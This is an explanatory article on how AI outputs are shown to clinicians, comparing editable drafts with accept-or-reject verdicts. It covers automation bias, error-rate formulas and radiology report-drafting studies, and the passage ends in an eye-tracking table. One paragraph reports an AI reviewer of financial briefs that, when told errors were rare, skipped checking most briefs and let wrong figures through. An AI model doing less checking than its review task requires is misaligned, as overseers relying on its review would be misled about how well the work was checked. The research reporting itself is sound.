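# Editable drafts and accept-or-reject verdicts: how AI outputs are presented to clinicians

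## Two ways to show a clinician what the AI produced

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark findings on medical images, write up consultations, draft replies to patients and suggest diagnoses or treatments. In most of these uses, a clinician checks the output before it affects the patient and is responsible for it afterwards. Software presents the output for checking in two main ways. An *editable draft* is AI-written text, a prefilled form or an outline that the clinician can edit before signing it into the clinical record. A *verdict* is a finding, score, category or recommendation from the AI that the clinician accepts or rejects without editing.

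Editable drafts and accept-or-reject verdicts are both in routine use. In February 2026 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a feature that listens during visits, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Cleveland Clinic's *Less typing more talking* describes a similar tool that more than 4,000 of 6,000 eligible clinicians were using within 15 weeks. The clinic requires physicians to review and approve the AI's text before it enters the record. Verdicts are equally established in imaging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers over 100,000 scans on which software predicted whether the patient had a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and nearly 400 radiologists agreed or disagreed with the prediction.

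When the AI's output is wrong, the patient depends on the clinician to notice. It is hard to tell whether the way the output is presented affects how likely the clinician is to do so, because most studies compare one design against using no AI. Comparing drafts with verdicts therefore usually means comparing separate studies that used different tasks and software.

### One radiograph, two screens

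In an invented case, a man arrives in an emergency department short of breath. His chest radiograph shows a small pneumothorax (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall) at the top of the right side. The AI misses it and reports a small pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on the left, where there is none. The miss could leave a partly collapsed lung untreated, and the false effusion could lead to an unnecessary ultrasound scan.

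With an editable draft, the radiologist opens the study and finds a report already in the reporting window: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal." A summary line at the bottom repeats the effusion. She has to check each sentence against the image, which shows a pneumothorax and no effusion. She then has to delete the effusion in both places, replace "No pneumothorax" with a description of the one she sees, and sign. She can also sign immediately, and both errors then enter the record under her name.

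In the accept-or-reject format, the clinician sees an outline over the base of the left lung. Next to the image are the label "pleural effusion", a score of 0.82 and two buttons, accept and decline. She declines. The panel doesn't mention a pneumothorax, so that finding reaches the record only if she sees it unaided and puts it into the report she dictates herself.

Radiology reports customarily list important negatives, so when the AI misses a finding, the draft falsely states that it is absent, while the panel leaves a blank. The radiologist can dispute the false statement, but she may also approve it without scrutiny.

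### Features that usually travel together

The two designs differ in several respects, which a product can combine in other ways. The most visible difference is that a draft is running text, a form or an outline, while a verdict is a label or a score. But the type of output is a poor guide to what the clinician will do with it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, describes a mock project in which software writes a full report for any chest radiograph that it classes as free of disease with confidence above 0.95. The radiologist can accept the report with one click, and the screen shows only the draft and the confidence score, with no marked regions on the image. The report is a draft, but accepting it is close to accepting a verdict of "normal". If the AI in the invented case had missed the pneumothorax but not reported a nonexistent effusion, software like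 this could well have written such a report for that film.

A more important difference is what happens if the clinician does nothing. In the draft, any sentence the radiologist leaves alone goes into the record when she signs, so she has to remove the false effusion to keep it out. In the verdict panel described above, the false effusion enters the record only if she accepts it. She has to add the missed pneumothorax herself under both designs. (A verdict system could instead file every finding that nobody declines, which would give it the same default as the draft.) Research on ordinary record software suggests that defaults matter. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers 24 small design changes in hospital systems. The most common kind was a changed default, which accounted for nine of them. Care improved with 19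 of the 24, although only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias. The designers chose those defaults to encourage the care they wanted, but a default that contains an AI error would presumably steer clinicians towards the error in the same way.

A radiologist can change a single word of a draft, such as "small" to "trace" or "left" to "right", but she must accept or reject a verdict as a whole, even when the finding is real and only the side is wrong. Verdicts are easier to monitor, however, because a computer can count each acceptance and rejection. Goldsmith-Pinkham reported that radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive calls and 97% of its negative ones, so the *override rate*, the share of verdicts that clinicians reject, was 16% for positive calls and 3% for negative ones. This rate includes both correct and mistaken rejections. Edits to a draft are even harder to interpret,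 because a changed sentence may reflect a corrected error or a preference in style.

Timing is a separate choice. In *concurrent reading*, the clinician sees the AI output while first examining the case. In *second reading*, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the output. Drafts tend to be used in concurrent reading because they save typing only if they are available before the clinician writes, but a designer can still withhold a draft until the radiologist has noted her findings. The mock project in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* includes a related check after the radiologist signs her report. The software compares the report with its own interpretation and flags large discrepancies for another review.

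The two designs also differ in whose words enter the record. A clinician who accepts or rejects an AI output still writes the report, perhaps with a coded label attached, whereas one who edits a draft signs a report worded largely by the AI. A colleague who later reads the edited draft cannot tell which sentences the radiologist considered and which she simply left in place.

Three mixed forms show how these features come apart.

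| Form | What the AI produces | If the clinician leaves the content alone | Smallest possible change | Whose words enter the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable draft | Text, form or outline | It enters the record on signing | One word | Mostly the AI's |
| Verdict | Label, score or recommendation | Usually stays out of the clinician's report | The whole answer | The clinician's, or a fixed label |
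| Prefilled structured report | Findings in a form | Depends on whether each finding needs confirming | One finding or one field | The template's |
| Text open to change only by instruction | Text | It enters the record on acceptance | Whatever the next version alters | The AI's |
| Pended order | A prepared order | It waits, and takes effect on signing | One order, or its text | The AI's or the template's |

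*Prefilled structured reports* break the text into findings, so a clinician can accept or reject each one within an editable draft. Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues (2024), in *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, describe one they built for chest radiographs at a German hospital. The software sends each finding, with its position and a high, medium or low probability, into a report template. The radiologist can change the position or probability, add a severity, click "reject AI finding" or "add to final report", and enter findings that the AI missed. In the invented case, she would reject the effusion with a click and enter the pneumothorax by hand.

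Their evaluation held the AI constant and varied only how residents wrote the report. Three residents reported the same 60 examinations, once as free text, once in an ordinary structured template that they filled in themselves, and once in the prefilled template. They saw the AI's marks on the image every time. Reports took 66.8 seconds on average with the prefilled template, 85.6 with the ordinary template, and 85.8 as free text. Two senior radiologists rated reports from the two templates about equally complete and correct, and both well above free text. So prefilling made reporting faster, while the template itself seems to account for the gain in quality. The study did not plant wrong findings to see whether residents removed them, and a few missed errors could easily fail to show up in ratings on a five-point scale.

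*Text that the clinician can change only by instruction* looks like a draft but offers less control. The radiologist types "remove the effusion" and the software generates the report again. She cannot edit the words herself, and she has to reread the whole report because sentences she had already checked may have changed. This is closer to receiving a series of page-long verdicts than to editing a draft. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a milder version, a button that adjusts physicians' own writing for brevity, format or simplicity.

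*Pended orders* are orders for drugs, tests or referrals that wait in the system for a signature. Epic describes software that picks out orders discussed during a visit and queues them for the clinician to verify, edit and sign. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes suggested orders in numbered rows, with text that the clinician can modify. Signing an order puts it into action, so an error the clinician misses leads directly to an unneeded scan or a wrong drug. The effort needed to sign or decline can also influence the decision. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing*, a trial plan that involves no AI, has clinicians sign a prepared referral from their inbox without opening each patient's encounter, and requires a justification from anyone who declines. That makes sense for a referral that guidelines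 support, but when an AI-generated order is wrong, the same design would make it easier to sign than to decline.

### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Psychologists studied how people supervise fallible machines long before such machines read radiographs, and the vocabulary comes largely from aviation and industrial control rooms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output against other available evidence, or to stop looking for that evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight and other tasks, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A *commission error* occurs when someone follows a wrong automated instruction without verifying it or despite contrary indications. An *omission error* occurs when someone fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In clinical terms, the false effusion that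 stays in the signed report is a commission error, and the pneumothorax that is left out is an omission error. The pneumothorax still counts as an omission when the draft explicitly denies it, because the miss is the same and the record lacks the same finding.

In one of these experiments, 80 undergraduates worked at a screen with a tracking task, a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had been watching the gauges all along. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average,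 and only one student never followed it.

The students in that experiment underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Their underestimate evidently did not make them check it. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. An AI system can therefore raise average performance while making people worse on the cases where it fails, which an average alone will not show.

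*Complacency* is an older and narrower idea than automation bias, and means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that covers both ideas, finds complacency where people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A radiologist with a full worklist and a ringing telephone is in that position. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link each idea to a different machine error. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. The effusion and the pneumothorax differ in the same way.

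In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguish three ways people make commission errors. They may never check the contrary information, check it but discount it, or look at it without taking it in. With the false effusion, the radiologist might never inspect the left lung base, might find no fluid there but defer to the AI, or might look at it without registering what she sees. In the earlier process-control studies that they review, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those participants had not checked it fully. A reminder to check helps only people who did not look at the contrary information.

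In the psychology of judgement, *anchoring* is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their final one. It can affect even a clinician who checks conscientiously. The radiologist who doubts the effusion may change "small" to "trace" when the image warrants deleting it. An editable draft allows such half-corrections and an accept button does not, though a radiologist who has just rejected a verdict may still hedge in her own report. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, contrasts clinicians who form hypotheses before they consult the system with clinicians whose judgement is anchored by its output. It presents these as ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed two groups. Second reading tries to ensure, by rule, that clinicians form their own hypotheses first.

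### Where the designs sit on the levels of automation

Engineers have a standard way of describing how much of a task a machine takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, or types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The level is how much the machine does within a stage. For decisions and actions, the paper uses a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

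The effusion label automates analysis. The software interprets the image, and the radiologist decides what to report and writes it. A verdict that recommends an ultrasound scan automates decision selection, at level 4. A pended order for the scan is at level 5, because the system places the order once the clinician signs. The editable draft is also at level 5, because the software has analysed the image, chosen which findings to mention and written the document, which takes effect when signed. The draft therefore automates more of the work than the bare finding does, even though it gives the clinician more freedom to change things. The scale measures how much the machine does and does not account for how finely a person can correct it.

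Some experiments suggest that a higher level of automation increases automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots who met icing in flight. Wrong information harmed the pilots' decisions more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the type of ice. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, however, people checked more when the system would act on its own unless they vetoed it, although differences in time pressure make that comparison less clear.

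Manzey and colleagues then tested this with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. One aid only diagnosed the fault, rather like a verdict. Another also listed repairs for the student to make. The most automated one made the repairs itself once the student confirmed, which is how a pended order works. The researchers expected stronger bias with more automation, but found complacency and automation bias with all three aids alike. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange about such models, agree with a critic that schemes based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scheme is a good way for a buyer to find out which parts of the radiologist's work a product has taken over, but it does not reliably predict whether she will notice when the product reports an effusion that is not there.

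## Predicting where errors will get through

A better way to predict whether the radiologist will notice the software's mistakes is to list the steps she takes to check its output and ask how each could fail. Engineers call this a task analysis. The table shows one for the invented radiograph, where the software reported a false effusion and missed a pneumothorax.

| Design | Step | How it can fail |
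|---|---|---|
| Editable draft | Read every statement | She skims, and "small left pleural effusion" sounds routine |
| Editable draft | Compare it with the image | She never looks at the left lung base, or looks without registering that it is clear |
| Editable draft | Notice what is missing | She checks only what the draft mentions |
| Editable draft | Repair the text | She deletes the effusion from the findings but leaves it in the summary, or adds a mistake of her own |
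| Editable draft | Sign | She signs before she has finished checking |
| Verdict | Form a view | She sees the outlined effusion first and has no view of her own to set against it |
| Verdict | Compare the two | She sees no fluid but assumes the software has detected something too faint for her |
| Verdict | Decide | She accepts because declining takes longer, or declines a finding that is real |
| Verdict | Record | She declines the effusion, then forgets to dictate the pneumothorax |

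If a clinician skips a step when reviewing an editable draft, the report still looks finished. An accept-or-reject panel requires her to click a verdict for each finding, but she can click without having formed a view.

### Why omissions should be harder to catch

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the draft contains no statement to compare with the source. To find an omission, a clinician has to go back to the source, work out what matters in it and look for each item in the draft, which is close to doing the task from scratch. The radiologist can check the words "No pneumothorax" against the image, but a visit note that leaves out a penicillin allergy may have no line about allergies to check.

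In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) showed how large this difference can be when the checker is a language model. They planted one error in a copy of each consultation note, then asked the model to judge notes against the transcript. Across eight versions of the checker, it scored the flawed copy below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. That method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight versions.

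Clinicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Perhaps the physicians seldom compared the drafts with the record closely enough to catch either kind. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that clinicians do have the weakness, but doesn't test this. Even if clinicians catch both kinds equally well, most of the errors left in AI-written notes will be omissions, because the AI makes more of them. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

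### What it costs to disagree

A radiologist who agrees with a draft only has to sign it. If she disagrees, she has to find every place where the error appears and write something better. Declining a verdict takes one click, the same as accepting it, unless the system also requires a reason. When the AI is only partly wrong, a draft is easier to correct, because she can change one word instead of declining the whole verdict and dictating the finding herself.

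The effort of disagreeing can also affect whether a clinician looks for errors at all. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who hands a task to an AI and decides how hard to check the result. Checking is worthwhile when its expected gain exceeds the effort it takes. The gain is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of spotting the error, times the net value of correcting it (the value of a corrected answer minus the work of redoing the task). So when redoing the task takes more work, the worker has less reason to check.

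In this model, a worker can check too little even without any psychological bias, because she makes the effort while someone else bears most of the harm from missed errors. A small difference in checking skill can also move a worker from careful checking to none. These are mathematical results about a rational worker, not observations of clinicians, but they suggest that a hospital should examine the time and incentives it gives staff before blaming them for inattention.

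### A formula for the errors that remain

Three quantities determine how many errors remain after checking. The AI's error rate is *q*. The *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the clinician notices and corrects. A *wrong override* is a correct AI output that the clinician changes or rejects, which produces an error, and *w* is the share of correct outputs to which this happens. Then:

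**final error = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)w**

The first term covers the AI errors that the clinician misses, and the second covers the errors that she introduces. The catch rate includes only errors that she both notices and corrects successfully. A clinician who notices 70% of the AI's errors and successfully corrects 75% of those has a catch rate of about 0.53.

Suppose a draft has d = 0.5 and w = 0.01, and a verdict has d = 0.7 and w = 0.03. These invented numbers represent a verdict panel that helps the radiologist catch more errors by making her decide about each finding, but also makes it easy to reject a correct finding. A hospital could estimate the real values by running a study with mistakes planted among the AI's outputs.

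| AI error rate (q) | Final error, draft | Final error, verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 8.4% |

At q = 10%, the draft leaves 5% of cases wrong through missed errors and adds 0.9% through wrong overrides, for a total of 5.9%. The verdict leaves 3% and adds 2.7%, for a total of 5.7%. The verdict is therefore slightly better, and its advantage grows as the AI gets worse. The draft is better when q is below about 9%, because the verdict's additional wrong overrides then outnumber the additional errors it catches. The crossover is the difference in w divided by the sum of the differences in w and d, or 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20).

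Checking can also do more harm than good. The final error rate exceeds the AI's own whenever q is below w / (w + d), which is about 2% for this draft and 4% for this verdict. Checking a very accurate AI therefore helps only if reviewers rarely override it wrongly, and even a high catch rate cannot make up for frequent wrong overrides.

### One draft, many statements

The example treats a draft as a single output, but a draft contains many statements. If a draft has 20 statements and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. So about 18% of such drafts contain at least one error.

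Real drafts can be longer. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, the AI's notes averaged 36.9 separate claims, compared with 19.1 in the clinicians' notes. If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, 31% of notes with 37 claims would contain an error. The paper also cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences, which found that 1.47% were hallucinations, meaning the source didn't support them. At that rate, 26% of 20-sentence drafts would contain at least one hallucination. None of these figures includes omissions.

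The assumption that errors occur independently is weak. Fox and colleagues describe a companion survey of three commercial note-writing products, which verified 618 findings of error in 565 notes. If these had been spread at random, about two-thirds of the notes would have contained at least one. Only 31.3% did, with an average of 3.5 findings each, although differences among the products may explain part of the clustering. Fox and colleagues conducted the survey themselves and work for a company that evaluates AI systems. *OmitEHR* (2026) also found several errors per document. Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that software had picked out in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. They confirmed 2.84 per summary when both had to agree, and 5.64 when one was enough. A clinician who finds one error in a draft therefore has good reason to keep looking, since fixing only that error before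 signing may leave others in the document.

Comparing the two designs requires applying q, d and w to the same amount of content. A 1% rate of wrong overrides introduces errors into 1% of entirely correct drafts if it applies to the whole draft, but 18% if it applies to each of 20 statements. A full draft should also be compared with a set of verdicts plus everything the radiologist writes unaided, including her own mistakes, because a verdict on one finding covers only part of a report.

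### When a draft costs more time than it saves

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adds up the time a person spends on AI-assisted work: requesting the output, waiting for it, checking it and repairing it. A clinical draft is usually ready when the clinician opens it, so the last two matter most. Clinicians also edit for style, so the number of repairs depends on how many drafts they edit and not only on how many are wrong. A draft saves time if:

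**checking time + (share of drafts edited × editing time) < time to write it unaided**

Suppose a clinician needs three minutes to write a reply to a patient, one and a half minutes to check an AI draft, and two more minutes to edit the draft if it falls short. With these invented figures, drafts save her time on average only if she edits fewer than 75% of them. If she edits every draft, each reply takes her three and a half minutes instead of three.

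*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. In real-world pilots, nearly all drafts needed edits, and they tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

A better AI cannot remove the time spent checking. Even if every draft were perfect, the clinician in the example would still need a minute and a half to check each one, so she could at best halve her time unless she checked less.

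A time saving therefore means little without a count of the errors that came with it. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task to find how many minutes each error can take up before the saving disappears. The prefilled report template at the German hospital saved 19 seconds per report compared with free text. If it let through one more error per 100 reports, it would save time overall only if each error took less than 32 minutes to correct. An untreated pneumothorax could do the patient far more harm than the loss of 32 minutes' work.

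### Catch rates fall when errors are rare

The worked example kept d constant while q changed, but people probably catch a smaller share of errors when there are fewer to find, partly because checking becomes less worthwhile. Lijo models checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which the chance of finding an error in V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A worker who minimises total cost stops checking when the AI's error rate falls below κ / (c − R), where c is the cost of a missed error and R the cost of repairing one. Above that threshold, she checks just enough to keep the rate of missed errors at the threshold, whatever the AI's error rate.

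With the draft in the worked example, errors got through in 5% of cases when q was 10%. If 5% is the threshold and a new version of the AI halves q, the radiologist stops checking, d falls to zero and errors still get through in 5% of cases. The upgrade saves her time without making the reports any safer. If a search takes one minute, a threshold that high would imply that a missed error is worse than a repaired one by the equivalent of only 20 minutes' work. That may be true if only the clinician's own time counts, but it is not true once harm to patients is included.

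Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It corrected every error when told the true error rate. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review.

Participants in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a visual search experiment, missed more targets when targets were rare, and *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites the same effect in medical imaging and baggage screening. These findings aren't about machine errors, but for someone checking an AI's output, the errors are the targets. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a more direct test, in which researchers varied how often an automated system failed. People caught more of the failures when the system was less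 reliable, but still did worse than people working manually.

Workload may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. The review *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists multitasking and the end of a shift among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a reliable system's errors. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased the errors participants made by relying on prescribing alerts.

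A hospital therefore cannot assume that its measured catch rate will hold after an upgrade. If rarer errors halved both catch rates in the worked example, the crossover would move from 9% to about 17%. Wrong overrides would presumably become less common too, because clinicians would disagree with the AI less often.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people using a redesigned display found errors in an AI agent's work faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Making outputs easier to check would be expected to improve accuracy, because it lowers κ.

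### What a single error rate conceals

The formula counts every error equally, but some do more harm than others. Suppose that 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong, nine trivially and one seriously, and that a trivial error does one unit of harm and a serious one does 50. A design that catches half of each kind leaves 29.5 units of harm per 100 outputs. Another design catches 75% of the trivial errors and 25% of the serious ones. It catches more errors overall (70% rather than 50%) but leaves 39.75 units. These numbers are also invented, and they ignore wrong overrides, but a buyer should ask for catch rates by severity because a design that catches more errors can still leave more harm.

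Counting errors can also hide how far a judgement has moved. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of consultations, an expert abandoned a correct estimate after inaccurate advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it left the experts' answers further from the truth.

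An average catch rate can similarly mislead, because the same software can help some clinicians and hinder others. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, which examined software that prompts readers to look at suspicious areas. The software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

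Even the measured value of q depends on the instructions reviewers are given. In the survey of note-writing products that Fox and colleagues describe, the share of notes in which reviewers found something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on those instructions. A vendor's error rate is of little use in the formula unless the vendor also discloses what its reviewers counted as an error.

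## Drafting imaging reports for radiologists to edit

Radiologists were editing drafts long before AI. In teaching hospitals, trainees write preliminary reports that senior radiologists correct and sign, and many radiologists start each report from a template describing a normal scan. AI drafting replaces the trainee's text or the template with a draft generated from the patient's images. Researchers have measured how long reporting takes with AI drafts in several hospitals, but they know much less about how many of the AI's errors radiologists catch.

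### From image to signature

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a drafting system in routine use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system in Chicago. When a radiograph is complete, a server receives the images, one earlier study for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. A model then writes a draft in about three seconds. The draft appears in the radiologist's usual reporting software as a template she can select. She compares it with the images, edits it and signs it. The software logs the draft, the final report and the time she took.

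Other systems deliver the text differently. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called Janus-Pro-CXR at three Chinese hospitals. The model runs on a separate computer, and radiologists copy its report into their own software. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), a study at University Hospital Aachen in Germany, AI filled in a form with eight drop-down fields for the heart and lungs.

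*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that combines accept-or-reject verdicts with an editable draft. The software lists each AI finding with a probability and a heat map showing where it is. The radiologist agrees or disagrees with each finding, and the software puts the accepted ones into a structured report that she can edit. If the AI finds nothing, she receives a normal report that only needs finalising.

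Radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong led two studies in which five radiologists worked from AI drafts of chest radiograph reports. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes one, in which they read 758 radiographs with and without drafts. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, the research team included staff of two Korean companies, Soombit.ai and Kakaocorp. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes the other study, in which radiologists reported 756 radiographs from drafts by KARA-CXR, a research model from Kakao Brain. Those drafts listed findings but gave no overall impression or recommendations.

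*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) was an early pilot that used simulated drafts. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, created them by inserting findings from the original reports of 20 chest CT scans into a normal template. Three readers, one qualified radiologist and two in training, edited either these drafts or the plain template.

### How much time drafts save

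The table gives reporting times in seconds. The figures from Acosta's and Sridharan's studies are medians, and the others are averages.

| Study | Readers and scans | Comparison | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Radiologists in routine practice, 23,960 radiographs | Same radiologists before and after they began using drafts | 189.2 | 159.8 |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 junior radiologists, 296 patients | Randomised groups, with one radiologist from each reporting every patient | 147.6 | 120.6 |
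| Acosta and colleagues | 3 readers, 20 chest CTs | Each reader had drafts for half the scans and a normal template for the rest | 573 | 435 |
| Hong's study in Health Imaging | 5 radiologists, 758 chest radiographs | Same radiographs with and without drafts | 34.2 | 19.8 |
| Khoobi and colleagues | 8 readers, 35 chest radiographs | Same radiographs three times, with AI last | 88.1 | 25.0 |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 8 radiologists, 1,054 chest radiographs | Same radiographs twice, with AI last | 120 | 32 |

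The time savings range from 15.5% to about 73%, and much of the spread probably comes from how the studies compared reporting with and without drafts. In the studies by Huang, Bai and Acosta, no radiologist reported the same scan twice, and drafts saved between 15.5% and 24% of the time. The readers in Khoobi's and Sridharan's studies saved more than 70%, but they had already reported the same radiographs without AI. They may have remembered some of them, despite gaps of at least two weeks, and they also had more practice by then.

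Practice does seem to affect reporting time. According to an online summary, *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* divided Hong's 756 radiographs into seven successive batches. Average reporting time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds over the batches, even though the radiologists had AI drafts throughout. They may have become better at using the drafts, or they may have checked them less.

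The Northwestern study is the largest of the six and took place in live clinical care. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 radiographs reported using drafts with an equal number reported by the same radiologists before they started using drafts. Reports with drafts took an average of 29.4 seconds less, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be as little as 8 seconds. Reporting times did not change detectably in a control group of radiologists who didn't use drafts, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the saving. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists could have used drafts more often for cases that looked easy.

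The Northwestern team later studied CT, where reports take longer. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025), a preview of a conference talk, reports that the study included 52,230 scans and that drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of the reporting time. The team again used earlier scans read by the same radiologists for comparison.

At Northwestern, drafts saved time even though radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft on chest radiographs and 63 per 100 on other radiographs. The researchers found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two groups. However, the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) cites a study of drafted impressions with the opposite result. Readers spent 18.3 seconds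 editing an AI-written impression, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed about twice as many words. An impression is only a few lines long and depends on the radiologist's judgement, so a draft saves less typing.

The time saved also varies between readers. In Acosta's pilot, one reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds with drafts, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. If a department buys drafting software based on average time savings, some of its radiologists may save no time.

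### How much of the saving comes from the template

Khoobi and colleagues separated the effect of the AI from that of the template it filled in. Two medical students and six radiologists in training reported 35 bedside chest radiographs from intensive care, first as free text, then with an empty template, and finally with a template that the AI had filled in. Reports took an average of 88 seconds as free text, 37 with the empty template and 25 with the prefilled one, so the template alone accounts for about 80% of the time saved. For the four more experienced readers, prefilling saved only another five seconds, which was not statistically significant.

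In the study by Jorg and colleagues, almost all of the saving came from prefilling the template. Khoobi's results likely differed partly because the readers had to type their free-text reports instead of dictating them. Their template was also very short, and every field defaulted to "none" or "normal". A buyer should therefore time AI drafts against the best template the department already uses. Acosta's readers had a normal template for comparison and still saved time with the drafts, although the study had only three readers.

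The template made reporting faster, but accuracy improved only when the AI prefilled it. Khoobi and colleagues compared each report with the majority view of six expert radiologists using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for free text, 0.60 for the empty template, 0.71 for the prefilled template and 0.81 for the AI alone.

Since the readers started from the AI's answers, their changes must on balance have moved the reports further from the experts' view. In the previous section's formula, their wrong overrides outweighed the errors they caught. The researchers had told them the AI was a work in progress that could make mistakes, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. The AI was also trained on radiographs from the same hospital, so it may have matched the local way of grading "mild" and "moderate" findings better than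 a student could. More experienced radiologists might have improved on the AI's answers.

Junior radiologists did improve the AI's drafts in the trial by Bai and colleagues. Five experts compared pairs of reports on the same patient. A majority preferred the AI's unedited report to an unassisted junior radiologist's in 30.4% of cases, which rose to 54.3% when a junior radiologist had edited the AI's report. The two studies measured quality differently, but the contrast fits the formula, since checking can improve drafts more when they contain more errors.

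### Where readers look

A draft might save time by reducing typing or time spent looking at the image. Khoobi and colleagues used an eye tracker, a camera that records where a person is looking, to distinguish these two effects.

| Time that readers' eyes rested on | Free text | Empty template | Prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiograph, less experienced readers | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
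| The radiograph, more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| The report, all readers | 11.4 s | 4.8 s | 3.6 s |

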